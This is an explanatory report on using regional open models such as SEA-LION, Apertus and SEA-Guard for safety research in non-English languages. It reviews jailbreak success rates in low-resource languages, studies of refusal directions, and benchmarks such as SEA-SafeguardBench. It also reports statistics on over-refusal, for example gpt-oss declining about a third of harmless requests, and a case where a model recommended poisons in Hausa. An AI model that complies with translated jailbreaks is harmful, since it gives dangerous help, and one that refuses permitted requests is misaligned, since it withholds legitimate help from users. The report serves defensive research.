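# Regional and non-English open models as bases for local safety research

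## What safety research in a local language needs from a model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The best-known ones come from companies in the United States and China. A regional model, as the term is used here, is one that an organisation outside those two countries has built or adapted, usually for the languages of its region. Examples include SEA-LION from Singapore, Apertus from Switzerland, the French company Mistral's models, and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates.

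Safety researchers study whether a model gives people harmful help or content, and how to prevent that without making the model useless. They have done most of this work in English. Someone in Jakarta or Kano who wants to study the harms that matter locally can use a regional model or another downloadable model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss or Alibaba's Qwen, which handle many of the same languages. The better choice depends a good deal on the kind of research.

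### How a model learns to write, and then to refuse

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed it a very large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's billions of parameters, also called weights, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. The resulting model can continue a text in any language with enough text in the training data, but it does not consistently answer questions or decline them.

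Those habits come from post-training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and express chosen values. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many then add preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt to adjust the model's weights in favour of the better ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs, while reinforcement learning typically relies on a separate scoring system.

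A model can easily over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests. The opposite error is complying with a harmful request, sometimes after a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give help it learned to refuse. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that a model complies with. Many services also run a separate safeguard model that labels prompts or responses as safe or harmful.

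An organisation that wants a model for its own languages has three options. It can train one from scratch, which costs by far the most but lets it choose the text, the tokens and the post-training. It can use continued pretraining, which means taking a foreign model as its base model (the existing model on which a project builds) and training it further on large amounts of raw text, often in new languages. Or it can use fine-tuning alone, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A university group can afford fine-tuning, but a few thousand examples change how a model behaves much more readily than they teach it a language. Both cheaper options start from the base model's safety training, which adaptation to a new language can weaken.

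Developers also differ in how much they publish. Some offer only a chat page or a paid interface, so outsiders can only send queries. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if the developer keeps everything else private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training recipe. There are many degrees of openness between these two. OSAI Index's *Apertus*, an entry in a catalogue of model releases, rates fourteen items, including the data, weights, code, documentation and licence. It treats the pretrained model and the finished one separately because a developer may publish the data for one and withhold it for the other. For Apertus, it records published training data and code, along with checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from many stages of training.

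### Why safety trained in English carries over badly

The problem became widely known in 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach published *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests in English and in translation into twelve other languages. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. The much-quoted figure for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training models, is 79%, but this counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of four such languages. Success rates in the individual languages ranged from 16% in Guarani to 53% in Zulu, while the rate in every better-resourced language was below 15%. That version of GPT-4 is long obsolete, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

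*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records, concludes that models remain more vulnerable to harmful requests in under-represented languages and in prompts that mix languages. It puts the rate of jailbreak failures in low-resource languages at more than seven times the rate in high-resource ones. The GPT-4 figures from 2023 yield the same ratio (79% against 11% for the high-resource languages combined), so this ratio may reflect an old model more than current ones.

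Most of the studies in the review trace the failure to pretraining. A model that has seen little Hausa represents it poorly, so what the model learned about harm in English doesn't transfer well. Unfamiliar scripts and complex word forms make this worse, because the tokeniser splits words into fragments. Post-training then adds mostly English examples. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training in high-resource languages improved models, while the same kind of training in low-resource languages barely helped, as one would expect if pretraining were the bottleneck.

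Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the gap inside the models. They recorded the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at the last token of each prompt. Subtracting the average activity on harmless English prompts from the average on harmful ones gives a direction, r, which earlier research had linked to refusal. The same subtraction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili gives a direction d. The share of the English signal that survives in the other language is then

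(r · d) / (r · r) × 100%.

This percentage was below 10% for nearly every pairing of model and language, and negative for several. Swahili in Llama was the one clear exception, at about 27%. Prompts with local cultural content differed from literal translations by only a few points. Oppong and colleagues take these results to mean that the models represent the harmful concept without connecting it to refusal. They analysed internal activity rather than generated answers, so it is unclear how well the percentage predicts a model's behaviour. Another study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues found a refusal direction shared by many safety-trained languages. The two results are compatible if the shared structure weakens as training text gets scarcer, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

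The gap now varies greatly from model to model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) adapts 200 harmful English requests into up to 60 languages. Some versions are translations, and others replace a generic term with a local group, event or institution. The paper also uses harmless versions of the same requests to measure over-refusal.

| Model | Complied, original English | Complied, translated | Complied, localised | Refused, harmless twins |
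|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

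English results are a poor guide to how safely a model behaves in other languages. Olmo, from the American Allen Institute for AI, complied with none of the harmful requests in the original English but with 13.7% of the translations, while Llama did worst in English. Qwen and gpt-oss hardly complied in any language, though gpt-oss also refused about a third of the harmless requests. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the last column probably overstates how often models refuse harmless requests. The judge was another OpenAI model and might favour gpt-oss, but the main results kept the same direction when two judges from a different model family scored a sample of answers.

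So poor transfer is not inevitable, at least for single requests like these. But a regional origin does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. In all three versions of the test, the 2025 Apertus models complied with such requests more often than Qwen did.

An average over 60 languages can hide a very poor result in one of them, so a local researcher cares about the score in their own language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reworked older results to show this. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali.

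### Two ways to miss a harm

Sometimes a model misses a harm because it is weak in the language. Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, asked gpt-oss-20b in Hausa about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, a common insecticide, and *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison whose name means roughly "rat's rice". The model described the first as the leaves of a tree and the second as an edible insect, and recommended both. In a survey of 61 people, 98% knew the products were toxic and the rest did not recognise them. The questions were leading, and one person's probing can't show how often the model fails. Still, more refusal training in English would not have helped here, because the model got the meanings of the words wrong.

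Poor command of a language can also make a model look safe. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, and often it had failed to engage with the Hausa. Refusal rates therefore need to be reported with a measure of ordinary competence. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026) describes weak safety and weak competence as paired problems. It cites a rise in harmful output from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa and Javanese, far above anything in the table, along with a drop of 20 percentage points in the ability to follow instructions.

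Even a model that is fluent in a language can miss harm that depends on local norms. The 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues gives the example of "banana", which in Southeast Asia disparages people of Asian descent whom the speaker regards as having taken on Western values (yellow outside, white inside). To detect the insult, a model needs examples of this usage that someone has marked as insulting.

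A translated benchmark is poorly suited to catching this second kind of failure. It starts from harms that English-speaking authors thought of, so it leaves out insults with no English counterpart. Translation also adds errors. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, reports shifts of meaning, bad grammar and culturally irrelevant content in machine-translated tests.

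Neuwinger and colleagues compared translated requests with localised ones, which gives some idea of how much translated requests miss. Localised requests were no stronger as attacks, and most models complied with them less often, but they exposed different failures. With the wording held fixed, fewer than half of the harmful behaviours exposed by either version were exposed by both. Of the failures that only one version exposed, about 45% appeared only with local names.

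Even these localised requests are adapted from English originals, with a language model supplying the local details, so they probably reveal little beyond the local forms of harms that English speakers already recognise. The alternative is a benchmark written in the local language by people who know the culture, such as the native portion of SEA-SafeguardBench for Southeast Asia. Such benchmarks are slow and expensive to make, so translation remains the main method.

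### What access each kind of work needs

Writing a benchmark requires the least from a model. The researcher only has to write prompts, send them and judge the answers; Inuwa-Dutse worked entirely through a public web page. Most multilingual safety research is benchmarking. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 86% of the studies they reviewed only benchmarked models. Any open-weight model is still useful here because others can rerun a test on the identical model years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted one.

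Researchers need a model's weights to turn it into a safeguard model or change what it refuses, because both involve altering its parameters. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on multilingual refusals and harmless answers. The success rate of attacks on the model fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. A round of DPO then reduced refusals of harmless requests to 5.3% and left attack success at 2.0%. The training also lowered the model's score on a test of school-level maths problems from 84 to about 68.

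Across the trained models, safety also improved in languages missing from the training data, almost as much as in those included. This seems at odds with the 2024 finding that safety training in low-resource languages barely helps. Newer models may represent more languages well enough for safety training to work. The same training recipe worked on Llama, Olmo and Apertus, which matters for a research group choosing a model.

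Research on a model's internal activity also needs the model's weights, but nothing else. Oppong and colleagues could apply the same analysis to Mistral, Llama, Qwen and AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages. In all four models, harmful prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic formed their own clusters, away from harmful English prompts, so the adaptation made no obvious difference to the overall pattern.

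Studying when a behaviour forms requires much more. Suppose a model refuses a request in Thai and grants it in Lao. A researcher needs checkpoints from throughout training to find out when the model's behaviour in the two languages diverged, and the training data to find out which documents were responsible. In a 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues recommend this kind of work, using influence functions, which estimate how much a given training example contributed to a given output. They found very little of it on safety across languages. Most such studies are impossible with Llama, Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen because their developers keep the training data private, which gives fully open regional models an advantage. Olmo is also fully open, but its developers trained it mainly on English.

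### Which languages and models researchers study

The 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues covered nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. English-only safety papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers on any other language, or on several at once, rose from 1 to 35. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Smaller languages appear mostly in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for instance, appears in only one paper, which covers about thirty languages and so has little room for anything specific to Afrikaans. Half of the English-only papers never mention that English is the language they study.

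Few model developers report safety work in more than one language. Of 24 highly ranked models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five of those reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) in more than one language. Meta published red-teaming results for Llama 3 in eight languages. Others then adapted the model to Indonesian, which was not one of the eight.

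The later review, by Krasnodębska and colleagues, covers datasets up to mid-2025 in 111 languages, most often Chinese, French and Italian. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced class, and under 8% included one from the least-resourced class. For African languages, Lemofouet and colleagues identified only three dedicated benchmarks.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also counted the models tested. Llama appears in 88 test cases, OpenAI's GPT series in 52 and Qwen in 43. Mistral comes fourth, and neither SEA-LION nor Falcon is among the most-tested families. The count may understate the use of regional models, because the review set out to exclude papers on a single language, where one would expect to find them. Apertus came out too late to be included. About 95% of the studies tested at least one open model, but the open models used were mostly American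 and Chinese.

The same review found that small models fine-tuned for a particular language were often safer than larger multilingual ones, which favours local work. The review describes this as a general pattern and gives no effect size, and a fine-tuned Llama would fit the pattern as well as a regional model would. Telling whether a regional model is the better base requires knowing what languages, files and permissions each model offers researchers, what safety work people have built on it and with what measured results, and what the nearest American or Chinese alternative achieved.

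## SEA-LION: a Southeast Asian model family built on foreign base models

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of open-weight models from AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore. The project began in 2023 under a S$70 million government scheme for language models (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). Most versions cover 7 to 13 languages, always including Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Tamil and Burmese.

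### From its own model to other people's

AI Singapore trained only the first version of SEA-LION from scratch, and every later version starts from another organisation's model. The first version came in two sizes. The model card for the smaller one, *SEA-LION*, describes a tokeniser with 256,000 entries, designed for the region's languages. AI Singapore trained the first version's chat model mainly on English and Indonesian examples.

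| Version | Released | Base model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | None | 3B, 7B |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8B |
| 3 | From late 2024 | Gemma 2 | 9B |
| | | Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B |
| 3.5 | 2025 | Version 3 (Llama) | 8B, 70B |
| 4 | From August 2025 | Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B |
| | | Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL | 4B, 8B, 32B |
| | | Apertus | 8B |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 | 27B |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 | 30B, 120B |

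AI Singapore has stopped using Meta's Llama for new SEA-LION models, but it has not settled on Alibaba's Qwen alone. Press reports in November 2025, such as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), described a move from Meta's models to Alibaba's. In July 2026, Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, also wrote of SEA-LION swapping Llama for Qwen. The version 4 models that AI Singapore lists include no Llama, but they do include Gemma and Apertus alongside Qwen. The Gemma model came out first, and version 4.8 uses Nemotron, from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. A model catalogue, LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, also lists a version 5 from November 2026 with Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma variants.

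The usual explanation for AI Singapore's switch from Llama to Qwen is that Llama performed poorly in the region's languages. This comes from a statement Alibaba, which is not neutral, sent to the Chinese newspaper that Global Times used as its source for *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Still, AI Singapore's earlier measurements agree with it. In the small-model comparison in *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 scored below Qwen2.5 on nearly every regional test. But Gemma 2 beat Qwen2.5 on all of them, so these scores don't explain a preference for Qwen. Help from the suppliers may also have mattered. Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen-based model, and AI Singapore trained the Gemma 3-based model on Google's cloud service.

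A change of base model can matter more to a safety researcher than a new version number. Refusals come largely from the base model's post-training, so a result from the Llama-based version 2 may not hold for the Qwen-based version 4.5. Version 4.5 could also inherit Qwen's refusals on political topics.

AI Singapore publishes more than weights, and in late 2024 it promised to be open about its pretraining data, fine-tuning data, training code and benchmarks. That promise covers only its own share of the training. The original pretraining data behind the Llama, Gemma and Qwen versions remains private, while the Apertus version comes closer to full openness. The records also conflict in places. The model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* describes continued pretraining on about 100 billion tokens, but the project's model list describes it as fine-tuned only.

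SEA-LION's licences vary by model. Version 1, the version 3 models in the paper by Ng and colleagues, and version 4.5 use the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The 70B model of version 3.5 uses Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. For the 32B Qwen model, one copy of the model card lists the MIT licence and another lists Qwen's terms of service. Anyone who plans to release a modified SEA-LION model should check the terms of both the exact model and its base.

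### The version 3 recipe

Ng and colleagues describe how they made the two smaller version 3 models. The Llama one went through these steps:

1. **Continued pretraining.** The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% code. They chose this mix after small trials of 10 billion tokens each. The full run took about six days on eight rented servers.
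2. **General instruction tuning.** About 9.5 million question-and-answer pairs, mostly in English, covered reasoning, mathematics and code.
3. **Regional instruction tuning.** Another 7.3 million pairs followed. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B had generated 5 million of them in Southeast Asian languages.
4. **Two merges.** The team combined the models from steps 1 to 3, then merged in the original Llama 3.1 Instruct and two other models of Llama descent.
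5. **Preference training.** They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token of a better and a worse answer, so it needs no reference copy of the model.
6. **Final merge.** They merged the models from before and after preference training into the original Llama 3.1 Instruct.

Merging means combining the weights of related models without further training. In its simplest form, if θ₀ is the shared ancestor and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are its descendants, the merged model is

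θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

where each λ sets how much of a descendant's change to keep. The methods in the paper also discard or rescale some of the changes. The purpose is to recover skills that training has damaged. Continued pretraining, for instance, had eroded the model's ability to follow instructions. The Gemma model needed fewer steps and ended up better.

The paper describes no safety step, mentions no refusal data and reports no safety or toxicity tests. The closest it comes is saying that preference training encourages "longer, more helpful and sensitive responses". The models probably learned any refusals from Meta's and Google's safety training, which the merges put back in, and perhaps from the answers that Gemma and Qwen generated for step 3. The team tested only general ability, so it is unknown how much of that safety training survived.

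### What regional training adds

AI Singapore measures its models with SEA-HELM, its own test suite. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes five parts: standard language tasks, abilities specific to chat models, linguistics, culture and safety. The suite first covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese. Native speakers help at every stage, and the developers use natively written material where they can. The suite scales scores so that random guessing gets 0. Researchers can use it on any model, not only SEA-LION.

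Comparing a SEA-LION model with the model it came from is the fairest way to see what AI Singapore contributes. Version 3 made large gains over Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the core language tasks, with scores rising from 51.5 to 60.5 in Indonesian, 45.3 to 55.9 in Thai and 15.4 to 43.6 in Tamil. The gains over Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B were smaller, at 2 to 7 points, and conversation scores fell in Indonesian and Thai. English performance improved over both models.

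The same results show how much the choice of base matters. Google's Gemma 2, without any further training by AI Singapore, beat the Llama-based SEA-LION on seven of the ten regional measures.

AI Singapore's technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) has a newer comparison that includes safety. The safety part of SEA-HELM now uses SEA-SafeguardBench, which tests whether a model can distinguish safe prompts and responses from unsafe or culturally inappropriate ones. The table compares the 120B model with its base, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.

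| Language | Overall, Nemotron | Overall, SEA-LION | Safety, Nemotron | Safety, SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

General ability improved in all seven languages, most of all in those Nemotron could barely handle. Tamil accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain in safety scores, while Filipino and Indonesian safety scores fell even as the model became more capable in both languages. A shortage of data might explain the drop in Filipino, which had no dedicated text in the continued pretraining, but Indonesian had plenty. The 30B model improved on Filipino safety, so there may be no stable pattern. The scores are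 also single point estimates, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The pairing also does not isolate the effect of regional text, because some of the improvement could come from a teacher model. During post-training, a much larger Nemotron model with 550 billion parameters scored the SEA-LION models' answers token by token, and they learned to imitate its preferences. The 120B model also gained far more than the 30B model despite training on less text in continued pretraining (33.5 billion tokens versus 150 billion), which suggests that the text alone does not explain the improvement.

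Using a foreign base also has a drawback that more data may not fix. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokeniser, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into roughly five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser did. Text in those languages therefore takes more computing to process and fills the model's context sooner. The report suggests this limits what further training can achieve, though Tamil's jump shows that large gains are still possible.

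### The Singlish alignment study

The most detailed safety work on a SEA-LION model concerns Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, which borrows from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. In *Safe at the Margins* (2025), Lim, Khoo and colleagues tried to stop a model from producing toxic Singlish. Five of the six researchers worked at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the sixth at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They chose SEA-LION v2.1 Instruct, a descendant of Llama 3 8B, as their base model because they expected its training data to capture Singlish better. They noted that it lacked explicit safety alignment.

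The team built the training data from posts on a Singaporean web forum and local sections of Reddit. They placed these posts in conversational templates, such as a request to continue a chat between two Singaporeans. For toxic posts, they used a refusal written by GPT-4o as the good answer and SEA-LION's own toxic reply as the bad one. For harmless posts, they kept SEA-LION's original reply as a good answer and included no bad answer. Each training run used 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

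They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). The last two both measure how much more likely an answer y to a prompt x has become since training began:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen starting model. DPO takes a pair of answers and widens the gap between r for the better one and r for the worse one. KTO handles each answer on its own, pushing r above a reference point if the answer is good and below it if the answer is bad. The reference point reflects how far the model has drifted overall. KTO can therefore learn from the harmless prompts, which DPO can't use because they have only one answer each.

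The researchers then tested the models on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts of the same kind. They also used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, to check the models beyond Singlish.

| Model | Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Refused toxic prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Toxic replies, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 16.3% |
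| SEA-LION v2.1 | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Same, KTO without harmless prompts | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat the figure in their review, but the paper's measurements don't support it. With the preferred method, supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO, toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. The 99% figure seems to describe refusals of toxic prompts, which rose from 9.3% to 99.6%, reducing non-refusals by over 99%.

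However, the true reduction in toxicity could be larger than 83%. If the model refused 99.6% of the toxic prompts and 8.7% of its replies counted as toxic, then most of the "toxic" replies must also have been refusals. Refusal and toxicity were judged by separate classifiers, and the toxicity classifier may have flagged refusals that repeated an offensive word. Two of the researchers had built that classifier, and the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. The drop on ToxiGen, from 19.5% to 5.9%, is better evidence that the training worked beyond similar prompts.

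Harmless examples made the biggest difference to over-refusal. When the team left them out of the KTO stage, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 30.6%, compared with 24.0% for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. KTO's advantage here therefore comes mostly from the data it can use. This matters for any language in which paired answers are hard to collect, since ordinary harmless conversations are much easier to gather.

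The preferred model also lost some helpfulness. Its score on an English test of following precise instructions dropped from 78.7 to 71.5, while its scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed. KTO alone left the instruction-following score at 79.9, so supervised fine-tuning caused the drop. KTO alone also produced fewer toxic Singlish replies than the preferred model (5.5% against 8.7%), despite refusing only about three-quarters of the toxic prompts. It must have answered many of the others civilly, which might suit a public chatbot better than refusing almost all of them.

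The study doesn't show whether SEA-LION was the right base. Before any safety training, SEA-LION gave slightly more toxic replies than Llama 3 8B and refused less often. The team didn't put Llama through the same training, so a fine-tuned Llama might have done just as well. Both are small models from 2024 that have since been replaced.

### Does fluency make a model harder to jailbreak?

In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships for AI products, says that English safety training transfers poorly to other languages. He argues that SEA-LION understands Southeast Asian languages and cultures better and is more resilient to jailbreaks in those languages. The article gives no measurements.

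The argument is plausible up to a point, since a model can't recognise harm in a request it doesn't understand. The Tamil results support it. Nemotron did no better than guessing at recognising unsafe Tamil, while the SEA-LION version scored 65.6. In Indonesian and Filipino, however, greater fluency came with worse recognition. A model can also recognise harm and still help with it. Learning better Thai makes a model better at carrying out harmful requests in Thai, unless its training also teaches it to refuse them in that language.

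The Singlish study comes closest to testing behaviour directly. It found that regional training left SEA-LION slightly more toxic than Llama, which is weak evidence against the claim because the study covers only toxic language in an English creole and a 2024 version of the model. A proper test would give a current SEA-LION model and its exact base the same jailbreaks, in Thai or Burmese for example, and would also count refusals of harmless requests. No published test of this kind turned up for any version, so the claim remains a hypothesis. AI Singapore now also offers SEA-Guard, a separate safeguard model, for extra protection.

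A non-exhaustive search found only one safety study from outside AI Singapore that chose SEA-LION as its base, the Singlish study by Lim and colleagues. Even that study came mostly from a government agency in the same city. The search found no comparable project from Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam or the Philippines, which are home to most of the people SEA-LION is meant to serve. Singapore's government has also included a SEA-LION model in a red-teaming challenge, but the challenge tested the model and didn't build on it.

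## SEA-Guard: a safety classifier for Southeast Asia and the choice of its base model

SEA-Guard is AI Singapore's family of safeguard models for English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It provides rare evidence on whether a regional base model helps, because the same team trained two SEA-LION models and Google's ordinary Gemma 3 on the same kind of data. The team also built the benchmark behind its main results, so the benchmark's design matters.

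### A benchmark from seven countries

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) collects 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English, Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and divides them into three sets. The five researchers come from AI Singapore, Google and VISTEC, a Thai research institute.

The general set tests language rather than culture. It takes 600 prompts, with responses, from three English benchmarks. Google's translation software produced first drafts in the other languages, and native speakers corrected them.

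For the local-topic set, native speakers proposed 1,338 cultural topics from their own countries, such as festivals, foods, laws and public figures. They wrote safe and harmful prompts about the same topics, in English and in their own language. One harmful Thai example is a request for a post insisting that a sky lantern festival doesn't disturb aircraft.

The taboo set starts from 120 things that people should not do in each country. The team turned each one into requests for content that encourages it, explains how to do it or presents it as acceptable, and GPT-4o wrote the responses. They dropped any request that GPT-4o refused, which probably removed some of the most blatant harms, and kept 215 prompts per country. Professional translators then translated the English text.

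Four annotators labelled each taboo item as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" means the text might upset some people without hurting anyone. Items with no clear majority are also labelled sensitive. Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for instance, divides opinion. Some verdicts might surprise an outsider. For example, the annotators saw nothing wrong with a newsletter telling people in Myanmar that they may touch Buddhist monks without asking.

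The appendices of an earlier version, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), show that 52% of the taboo prompts were ultimately labelled "sensitive". The scoring therefore depends heavily on how that label is counted. The researchers count a sensitive prompt as safe, because a model can still answer it carefully, but they count a sensitive response as harmful.

The 50 annotators were all university students with good English, and may find different things offensive than older or rural people do. Only three were Filipino, so it is unclear how each Filipino item got four votes.

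### How existing models scored

The main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A safeguard model gives each text a probability of being harmful, and its operator chooses the threshold above which texts are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 100, while random guessing scores roughly the percentage of harmful texts in the set, so the same score can be good on one set and poor on another.

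Tasawong and colleagues say they tested 20 models, but their results table lists 24. Prompt scores averaged 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on all three sets, with Tamil and Burmese the weakest. Most models did well on the local-topic prompts but far worse on taboos. The local-topic prompts were presumably easier because harmful intent is often obvious even to a reader who doesn't know the topic.

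The table compares two models on prompts in the local languages. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's safeguard model. Gemma 3 27B is an ordinary chat model instructed to classify the text.

| Language | General, Llama Guard 3 8B | General, Gemma 3 27B | Taboo, Llama Guard 3 8B | Taboo, Gemma 3 27B | Taboo prompts labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 85.7 | 84.6 | 6.5 | 53.3 | 4% |
| Filipino | 90.0 | 88.2 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 40% |
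| Indonesian | 91.6 | 88.0 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 16% |
| Malay | 91.2 | 87.4 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 21% |
| Tamil | 90.6 | 86.6 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 20% |
| Thai | 91.6 | 88.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 92.1 | 89.3 | 58.7 | 67.0 | 20% |

In every language, the untuned Gemma beat the specialised safeguard on taboos but lost to it on general prompts. Safety training on generic harms seems to help little with local ones. The Burmese taboo scores are weak evidence because they rest on only eight harmful prompts.

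Across all models, prompt scores fell by about 36 points from the general set to the taboo set. The researchers attribute this to a lack of cultural knowledge, but about 58% of the general prompts are harmful, compared with only 22% of the taboo prompts, so a model guessing at random would also lose about 36 points. The response scores are better evidence, because the harmful share of responses is similar in the two sets (42% and 38%) and scores still fell by 21 points.

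### From a requirement to 870,000 examples

Training a safeguard model requires far more labelled text than 50 students can write, so in *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had language models generate nearly all of the training data.

The process starts with a short requirement that combines a country, one of 53 topics, a type of request and an intended label. One such requirement is for a sensitive prompt that asks for recommendations about religious food prohibitions in Singapore. Software picks combinations that are still rare in the dataset to keep it balanced. A language model then expands the requirement into a detailed guideline, similar to the instructions for a human annotator, with local places, dishes and events to mention.

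Next, Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B, the largest of the Gemma-based SEA-LION models, writes prompts from the guideline in English and the local language. It writes as six personas: a foreigner in the country and local people of five generations. The country matters because neighbouring countries can share a custom but differ in its details. During Songkran, the traditional new year festival, Buddhist bathing comes at the start in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so advice that is right in one country is inappropriate in the other. A prompt about "Southeast Asian" new year customs would not capture this difference.

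Four models then answer the prompts: a 70B Llama, Gemma 3 27B, the same SEA-LION model and gpt-oss-20b. This trains SEA-Guard on different styles of response. The pipeline also paraphrases the prompts, which makes SEA-Guard less likely to learn particular wordings.

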